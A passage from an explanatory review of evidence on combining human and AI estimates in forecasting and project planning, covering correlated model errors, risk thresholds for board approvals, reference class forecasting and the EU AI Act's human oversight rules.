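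Compared with the better of the two alone, people and AI together scored g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. When the AI also explained its answers, the estimates were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI is reliable. A persuasive explanation that people can't check may make them more likely to believe a wrong answer.

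None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for project planning, where feedback arrives months later, often after the plan has changed. The manager could get faster feedback by recording her own estimate, the chatbot's and the actual hours for each short stage of testing. This would show her whether to trust her own estimates or the chatbot's on tasks of that length, though not necessarily on a whole project.

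### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting experiments are closer to planning because nobody knows the answer when people make their estimates. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a transport share index, the number of commercial flights worldwide and the exchange rate of the ruble. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

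The average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants could be chance, and it depended heavily on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant still helped. When the researchers asked it directly for six forecasts, all were too high, by 13% to 471%. A likely explanation is that many people did not know the right order of magnitude for figures such as the number of flights in operation. An assistant that is 46% too high on that question can still help someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. The manager already knows that a payroll migration takes months, not days, so she has less to gain from an assistant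 this inaccurate.

The experiment also can't show that people and AI together forecast better than either alone, because Schoenegger and colleagues did not score the assistants' own forecasts in the same way as the participants' and had no group without a chatbot. They gave every group a chatbot so that the benefit of an assistant would not simply reflect more attention to the questions. The result is evidence that forecasting advice helps, but not that people improved on the advice they received.

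### Checking a guess with AI

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, scored forecasts made by AI alone. In this pilot study, people in teams of three forecast the answers to yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. Some teams worked without AI, and others had one of four language models. Each person entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

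| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 0.035 |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Ming suggests that they used the model to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. That would fit the experiments where a chatbot supplied evidence for whatever people already believed. The people who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than each of the four models, which would be synergy.

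Both findings are fragile because each group had only nine people, and they chose for themselves how to use the AI. The results may therefore reflect differences between the people rather than in how they used it. The nine who reasoned back and forth scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility than the other AI users. Members of each team also discussed the same ten questions, so a few teams with difficult questions could account for much of a group's score. Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't avoids sorting people afterwards, and it shows a much smaller difference. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without it and much worse than the models alone.

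The pilot gives a planner no reason to avoid writing down her own estimate first, as long as she doesn't ask the chatbot to confirm it.

### Professional forecasters and bots

The best human forecasters and the best AI systems are now so close in accuracy that averaging their forecasts has a realistic chance of beating both. In the summer 2026 round of a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from another comparison of AI with elite forecasters.

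We can't infer from a tie between the teams how a joint team would do, because that depends on whether people and bots make different mistakes. If they misjudge the same questions, averaging their estimates helps little. A larger team of bots did worse than the best ten. All 274 together trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, even though they included the ten that had almost matched them.

The tie also involved professional forecasters with strong records, who answered questions about public events. A typical manager would probably forecast such events less accurately, but she knows things about her own project that no bot can look up.

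Combining people with weaker algorithms has had mixed results. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which researchers and trading programs bet on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. They could compare joint markets with people alone and programs alone in three fields. The joint market was the most accurate in sociology and, by a tiny margin, in economics. In psychology, people alone were more accurate than the joint market, with an average error of 0.378 compared with 0.523. Each field had only five findings, and the programs were not language models.

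### A tournament of new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that a language model ranked new ventures better than people did, and that adding a person's judgment didn't help. The study asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most. The projects had started after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorized the results. Each model compared every pair of projects, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, while three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

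| Ranking | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| 346 managers together | 0.19 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Two best models combined | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor to the best model lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Adding a second strong model raised it to 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance. Csaszar and colleagues call the drop an "augmentation trap", in which letting a person adjust a model's answers can make them worse when the model is clearly better at the task.

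Different weights would hardly have helped, because the investor's ranking contained almost no useful information that the model's lacked. If the combined ranking gave the model and the investor equal weight, the published correlations imply that their two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. Even with the best possible weights, the combination would then have reached only 0.74.

The managers did better when judged by their top picks. Their five highest-ranked projects together raised 85% as much as the true top five, about the same as the best models' picks and well above the best investor's 50%. The managers were bad at ranking mediocre projects but good at spotting the few large successes. The sample was also small, at 30 projects, and the gap between the best model and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The researchers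 identified the best model only once they knew the outcomes. In a second sample of 26 projects, models that had done well before tended to do well again, but their order changed considerably.

More important for planners, a model can rank projects well even if its estimates of their duration are very biased or their chances of success are inflated. A model that predicted half the actual duration of every project would still rank them perfectly by duration. A company could use such a model to identify which projects will take longest, but not to set their deadlines. The tournament measured only rank order and money raised, so it doesn't show whether the best model was optimistic.

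It also gave people and models the same 500-word summaries. The payroll manager, by contrast, knows that her best tester is about to go on leave and that the old records are a mess. If she doesn't tell the chatbot, she has reason to give her own estimate more weight. If she does, her advantage shrinks, though the chatbot may still misjudge how much those facts matter.

### Evidence from recorded projects

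No published study appears to have checked project estimates that people made with a language model against how long the projects took or what they cost. The closest studies used older kinds of AI or conventional statistics.

*Hybrid Human-AI Forecasting for Task Duration Estimation in Ship Refit* (Li and Lafond, 2023) examines combining human and AI estimates of how long ship refit tasks will take. Chakravorti and colleagues summarize related work by Li's group, in which combining expert judgment with machine-learning predictions produced more accurate task durations and schedules that held up better. Those predictions came from models built for the task, not a general chatbot.

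Software projects provide more detailed evidence. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) used four archives of completed projects. One of them, with 145 projects, also contained a human estimate from the start of each project. The study combined this estimate with those from three statistical models, which predicted effort from the size of the software. It repeatedly set aside 30% of the projects for testing and used the rest to fit the models and choose how much weight to give each estimate.

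The table converts their results into the factor by which a typical estimate missed the actual effort.

| Estimate | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| Human estimate alone | 1.27 |
| All four sources, equal weights | 1.58 |
| Weights based on each source's past accuracy | 1.37 |
| Weights that also allow for shared errors | 1.28 |

Equal weighting made the estimates much worse, because it gave three quarters of the weight to models that were far less accurate than the human. Weighting by past accuracy helped, but it did not account for the similarity of the three models' errors. Those errors had an average correlation of 0.92, so the models were almost one source counted three times. A rule that allowed for this correlation put nearly all the weight on the human and did about as well as the human alone. A manager who averages her own estimate with answers from three similar chatbots risks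 giving the chatbots too much weight.

Here the human was the better forecaster, the reverse of the Kickstarter result. A plausible reason is that the statistical models used only the size of the software, while the human estimators probably knew much more. The human estimates may also look better than they were, because staff sometimes adjust the work to fit the hours they have. The result is a reason to avoid careless averaging, but it doesn't settle how well AI can estimate, since a current language model that reads the full project documents could do much better than these three models.

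In the other three archives, which had no human estimates, combining the models reduced the average error by between 1.3% and 8.6%, but all these gains could be due to chance. In an earlier simulation, *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026), the gain from combining sources shrank as their errors became more correlated. Weighting four simulated sources by past accuracy gave an error 42.2% lower than that of the best single source when their errors were independent. The advantage fell to 4.4% at a correlation of 0.6, and at 0.8 the combination was worse than the best source.

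Researchers also disagree about when human judgment helps most. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* concludes that it remains critical in complex, uncertain problems and where data are scarce. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast short-term, while human adjustments helped in stable conditions over longer periods. Neither finding settles how much human judgment would help with a payroll migration, which is long, uncertain and short of data.

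### Rules for combining estimates

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for yes/no questions, such as whether a project will finish within six months. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 52.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.75). They disagree in 40% of cases, and a second person then decides. The second person gets 70% of those right, which adds 28% and brings the total to 80.5%. That is better than the AI alone and slightly better than a majority vote of three people (78.4%), and a second person is needed in only 40% of cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, however, this rule would be right only 86.8%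 of the time, and following the AI alone would be better.

Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six sets of existing decisions, two of them geopolitical forecasts. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it does not protect against optimism that the person and the AI share. If the manager and the chatbot both wrongly expect the payroll project to finish on time, they agree, so the second person never sees the question.

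For durations and costs, the manager needs a record of past errors. She can build one more easily for a chatbot than for a colleague, by giving it the original plans of finished projects, each in a fresh chat, and comparing its estimates with what happened. She must first remove from the plans her own estimates and anything that reveals the outcome. When the company changes to a new model, she can repeat the test instead of waiting years for a new record.

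Suppose a planner expects a payroll migration to take six months, and a chatbot that hasn't seen her figure estimates eight. Past projects took on average 40% longer than she had estimated and 10% longer than the chatbot had estimated. She should use that record to correct each source's bias before she combines the two estimates.

| | Her estimate | Chatbot's estimate | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
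| As given | 6 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Corrected for past bias | 8.4 months | 8.8 months | 8.6 months |

Without the correction, she would get only eight months even if she ignored her own estimate. After the correction, every weighting gives between 8.4 and 8.8 months, so the choice of weights hardly matters. If the corrected estimates were still far apart, she would have to decide how much to trust each one. If one source had been much more accurate in the past, she could reasonably rely mainly on it. If the difference were small, or there were few past projects to compare, a plain average would be reasonable. In the smallest of Ihsine and Ihsine's archives, with 63 projects, equal weights did better than every more elaborate rule.

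## Relying on AI estimates when approving high-stakes decisions

Suppose the payroll manager's plan goes to her company's board for approval. The new system would save $1 million, but a failed switch that left thousands of people unpaid would cost $50 million. The decision depends mainly on the risk of that failure, and the board may have only a chatbot's estimate of it. Most of the evidence on relying on such estimates is indirect. It comes from forecasting, cybersecurity and construction, and from tests in which models judge the same claims.

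### The approval threshold

If p is the risk of failure, the expected result of approving the plan is:

expected result = $1 million − p × $50 million

The average result is zero when p is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A board that cares only about the average should approve the plan if the risk is below 2% and reject it above that. A board that could not survive a $50 million loss should set a stricter limit.

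| Risk of failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million gain |
| 2% | Zero |
| 4% | $1 million loss |
| 10% | $4 million loss |

Suppose a project brings in $1 million even if it fails, but failure costs $50 million. If the chatbot estimates a 1% risk of failure and the true risk is 4%, an expected loss of $1 million looks like an expected gain of $500,000. The same three-point error would not change the decision if failure cost $2 million, because the project would then be worth approving at any risk below 50%.

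A best guess below the threshold is not enough to justify approval, because the board also has to consider how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot's 1% is right, and a 20% chance that the chatbot has missed a problem that raises the risk to 10%. The average risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, and approving the plan loses $0.4 million on average.

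### When one model plans, estimates and advises

A company might use the same AI assistant to write a plan, estimate its risk and advise the board. Suppose the old payroll records contain thousands of duplicate entries, but the assistant has no information about them. Its plan will have no step for removing them, its risk estimate will leave out the failures they could cause, and its review for the board will probably miss both omissions. The board will see a plan, an estimate and a recommendation that agree, but all three depend on the same mistake. Models also tend to overstate the chance that their own work will succeed.

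Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table applies the formula to a planning model that accepts 10% of false claims.

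| Reviewing model | Correlation of errors | Both accept a false claim | Planner's errors that the reviewer also accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 5% of false claims, independent errors | 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Accepts 5%, some shared errors | 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Accepts 5%, as much overlap as possible | 0.69 | 5% | 50% |
| Copy of the planner with identical errors | 1 | 10% | 100% |

An independent reviewer would catch 95% of the planner's errors, but an exact copy of the planner would catch none, so its agreement would add no evidence. Because a model's answers vary somewhat between chats, a second chat with the same model may catch a few.

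Adding a model from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgments, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

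Better models may also share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

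Adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagree on many of the items, so unanimous models may be more reliable on clearer questions.

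Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about public events. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the pattern, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome can itself produce correlation. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misjudgment. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

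All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A bias like this becomes more expensive when a company relies on one model for many decisions. If a chatbot estimates a 1% risk for each of ten projects like the payroll switch and the true risk of each is 4%, the company will expect to gain $5 million when the true expected result is a $10 million loss.

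### Listing risks

A chatbot can be good at naming what might go wrong without being able to estimate how likely it is. *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 16 Finnish construction professionals. In early 2023, they all answered the same questions about renovating a 1930s health center in Helsinki, part of which would stay open during the work. Each answer listed the risks, analyzed the most critical ones and proposed ways to control them. Human reviewers then scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing that one came from an AI.

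| | GPT-4 | Average of the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Analyzing risks | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Controlling risks | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Overall | 8.6 | 5.7 |

No professional had a higher average score than GPT-4. Reviewers praised the breadth of its answer, but several found it generic or thought some of its measures would be hard to carry out. One wrote that it left out critical risks, including the safety of people outside the site. Some professionals answered very briefly, and they may have had less time or motivation than they would on a paid project.

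The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved greatly. Its design also limits its use to a board, since the reviewers judged how good each answer looked and nobody checked which risks later occurred. The questions also didn't require probabilities. Even an excellent list of 40 risks can leave a board unable to tell whether the chance of failure is 1% or 4%, and it could mislead a board that takes its length as proof that the plan covers everything.

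A model can also calculate with probabilities someone else has supplied. Bijańska and Wodarski (2024), in *Use of ChatGPT-4 to set the project's reserve budget*, gave GPT-4 the probability and cost of seven events that could change the cost of a 1 million zloty project. They asked it to simulate the project 10,000 times and calculate the reserve needed for 50%, 80% and 90% confidence that it would be enough. They judged 50 of 60 runs correct. In two of the others, GPT-4 put the expected reserve at over a million zloty instead of about 64,500, apparently because it had added the whole project budget.

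Some of GPT-4's unusual answers were more accurate than the researchers' own. Bijańska and Wodarski fitted a normal curve to the simulated costs, which gave reserves of about 64,500, 137,500 and 172,500 zloty. In a few runs, GPT-4 took the reserves directly from the simulated costs and got 20,000, 110,000 and 200,000, the same figures that an exact calculation for the seven events gives. A board should therefore ask for the calculation as a spreadsheet or program that someone can check. Even a correct calculation depends on the seven probabilities, which the company had supplied.

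### Estimating how likely the risks are

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared human and model estimates of the probabilities and quantities themselves. They asked how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Their model of the risk multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

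Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors for AI systems of increasing ability, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates in the roles of five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three quantities are each half as large and the chance of success is the same, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

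The study by Murray and colleagues had no recorded outcomes to compare the estimates with, so nobody knows whether the model's or the experts' were closer to the truth. The model's estimates had some internal problems. It sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI than from a less capable one, although the more capable AI could do everything the other could. Its uncertainty ranges were also narrower than the experts'. The experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of their figure for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

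In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later repeated the ransomware estimates with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and traced one of these gaps to the wording of the question. According to the background material, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay lose $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they meant only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' median.

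The board could make the same mistake with the cost of failure. If a project has a 4% chance of failing and a failure costs $50 million, the average cost over all such projects is $2 million. A chatbot asked for "the cost of failure" might give either figure. If it answers $2 million and the board multiplies that by 4% again, the board gets an expected cost of only $80,000, which makes the plan look very safe. The board should ask separately for the chance of failure and the cost if failure happens.

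### Reference class forecasting

The board can check an estimate against the results of similar projects. Suppose the company has completed ten comparable projects and divides the actual duration of each by its original estimate. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6. A new plan allows 100 days for testing. If the new estimate is like the old ones, multiplying it by these ratios gives a range of likely durations from 90 to 260 days.

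| Days allowed | Past projects that would have finished in time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 of 10 |
| 135 | 5 of 10 |
| 170 | 8 of 10 |
| 260 | 10 of 10 |

The median ratio is 1.35, halfway between 1.3 and 1.4, so the corrected best estimate is 135 days. A board that wants about 80% confidence should allow 170 days, based on the eighth smallest ratio, 1.7. With only ten past projects, the true confidence is somewhat lower, at 73%. If all eleven projects are ranked by overrun, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so it has an 8 in 11 chance of taking no more than 1.7 times its estimate.

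Ten past projects are far too few for a decision with a 2% threshold. If missing a fixed date would cause the $50 million failure, the board needs a duration that the project has a 98% chance of meeting. Even 260 days gives only a 10 in 11 (91%) chance. To reach 98% this way, the board would have to plan for the largest overrun among at least 49 past projects.

An AI assistant can do much of the tedious work. It can search old files for similar projects, extract the planned and actual dates, and sort the cases by size or type. It can also make mistakes that are hard to see in the final figure:

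- **It may drop inconvenient cases.** If it leaves out the two slowest projects as "not comparable", the median falls to 125 days, and 150 days appears to cover seven of the eight that remain.
- **It may use the wrong estimate.** A project first planned for 100 days, replanned for 180 and finished in 190 has a ratio of 1.9. Measured against the revised plan, the ratio is only 1.06.
- **It may overlook abandoned projects.** These have no completion date and so no ratio. If the company also abandoned three similar projects, only 8 of 13 finished within 1.7 times their estimate, or 62%.
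- **It may invent cases.** A chatbot without access to the company's files can produce plausible projects and figures that don't exist.

Someone should therefore choose the criteria for what counts as a similar project before seeing the ratios, and check each case against an original document. The ratios apply only to estimates made in the same way. If staff produced the old estimates and a chatbot produced the new one, the chatbot may already have allowed for overruns, and the correction would count them twice.

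Lorenz and Fritz found some evidence that models use comparable cases well. They gave models the success rates of various AI agents on cybersecurity tests, left out one result and asked for an estimate of it. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other results. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and tests, the estimates had little or no useful relationship to the results. A chatbot probably needs a description of each past project as well as its numbers.

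An average error of five percentage points is good for success rates that can range from 0% to 100%, but it is larger than the gap between a 1% and a 4% risk. Errors may be smaller for rare events, but this test doesn't show that. The models' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

### Safeguards and their evidence

**Recording a human estimate first** gives the board a figure that the chatbot could not have influenced. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to look for something that the staff or the chatbot missed. Ihsine and Ihsine simulated this by comparing a model's estimates with a group's separate judgments. The size of the gap was a good guide to the model's largest errors, with a ranking score of 0.91 when the model's and group's errors were independent and at least 0.88 when they partly overlapped. But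 the simulation gave some of the model's estimates an extra error that the group never shared, so the gap was bound to reveal many of those estimates. Comparing estimates would not reveal a risk that both the staff and the chatbot had overlooked.

Recording a range with the estimate may also help. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure as a way to reduce overconfidence. If the manager writes that the risk is probably 3% but could plausibly be 8%, the board learns more than it would from "about 3%".

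**Withholding the target from the AI** has good support from the anchoring experiments. For an approval, the company should also remove the 2% threshold and any earlier risk estimate from the question and the attached files. If the chatbot is given the 2% threshold, it may give a figure just under it, although researchers do not seem to have tested this directly.

**A separate reviewer** helps only if it can catch what the planner missed. Telling the same model to act as a skeptical risk officer changes little. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, one model's estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points across expert roles, and by only 0.5 after a round of feedback. Estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different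 models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

Other research on forecasting supports using a different model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that a second forecast from the same model improved accuracy only a fraction as much as one from a less similar model of comparable skill would. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination, because its errors were the least like the others'. These gains are in average accuracy over many questions, so they don't mean that Grok would identify the duplicate payroll records if nobody had mentioned them. A person who has inspected the records is a better check on that risk than another model given the same plan.

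Asking two models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some of the errors they share. If both accept "the switch will finish by June" and, in separate chats, also accept "the switch will not finish by June", each has contradicted itself. Gorbett and colleagues found that this kind of check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, depending on the test. It can't expose errors that both models make consistently.

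**Scoring past estimates** works well for durations, because every finished project provides a result, but poorly for rare failures. If the chatbot estimated a 1% risk for each of 20 past projects and none failed, that record is weak evidence that the estimates were right, because even with a true risk of 4%, the chance of no failures would have been 44% (0.96²⁰). It would take 74 projects without a failure to bring that chance below 5%, and few companies have run that many similar projects.

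The company can learn faster by scoring its estimates for the steps that lead to a failure. Suppose the payroll switch fails only if the new system produces wrong payslips and the staff then cannot return to the old one. If wrong payslips have a 20% chance, and the staff would then have a 20% chance of being unable to return, the risk of failure is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Events with a 20% chance occur often enough to score over a few dozen tests or rehearsals. The staff need to rehearse the return under realistic conditions, because the fault that spoils the payslips could also damage the backup.

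### Legal duties and the value of a human check

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies that provide these systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on AI output, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. The article comes closest to requiring an independent reviewer for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

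An amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A general chatbot that estimates how long a payroll project will take would probably not count as high-risk, so most boards will have to set their own rules.

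It is also uncertain how much difference the duty would make. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does too little about the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on AI. It also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Knowing about a bias does not remove it, as warnings about anchoring showed.

A more basic objection is that human review may make decisions worse. A speaker quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea, although people do not always judge AI decisions well. Experiments support this concern. On tasks where AI did better than people, people using AI did worse on average than the AI alone.

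However, accuracy is the wrong measure for a high-stakes approval, because approving a bad project and blocking a good one have different costs. Suppose an AI approves 60 projects like the payroll switch. Of these, 54 have a 1% risk and are worth an average of $0.5 million each, while 6 have a 4% risk and lose an average of $1 million each. A human reviewer then blocks 10 of the 60.

| Projects the reviewer blocks | Change in correct decisions | Change in expected result |
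|---|---|---|
| 4 bad and 6 good | 2 fewer | $1 million better |
| 1 bad and 9 good, as if chosen at random | 8 fewer | $3.5 million worse |

In the first row, the reviewer is wrong more often than right but still saves the company money. Blocking AI-approved projects saves money if more than a third of those blocked are bad. Approving projects that the AI rejected is harder to justify, because more than two thirds of them would have to be good. With these costs, a board could let reviewers block an AI-approved project if they have a specific concern, but require much stronger evidence before approving one the AI rejected.
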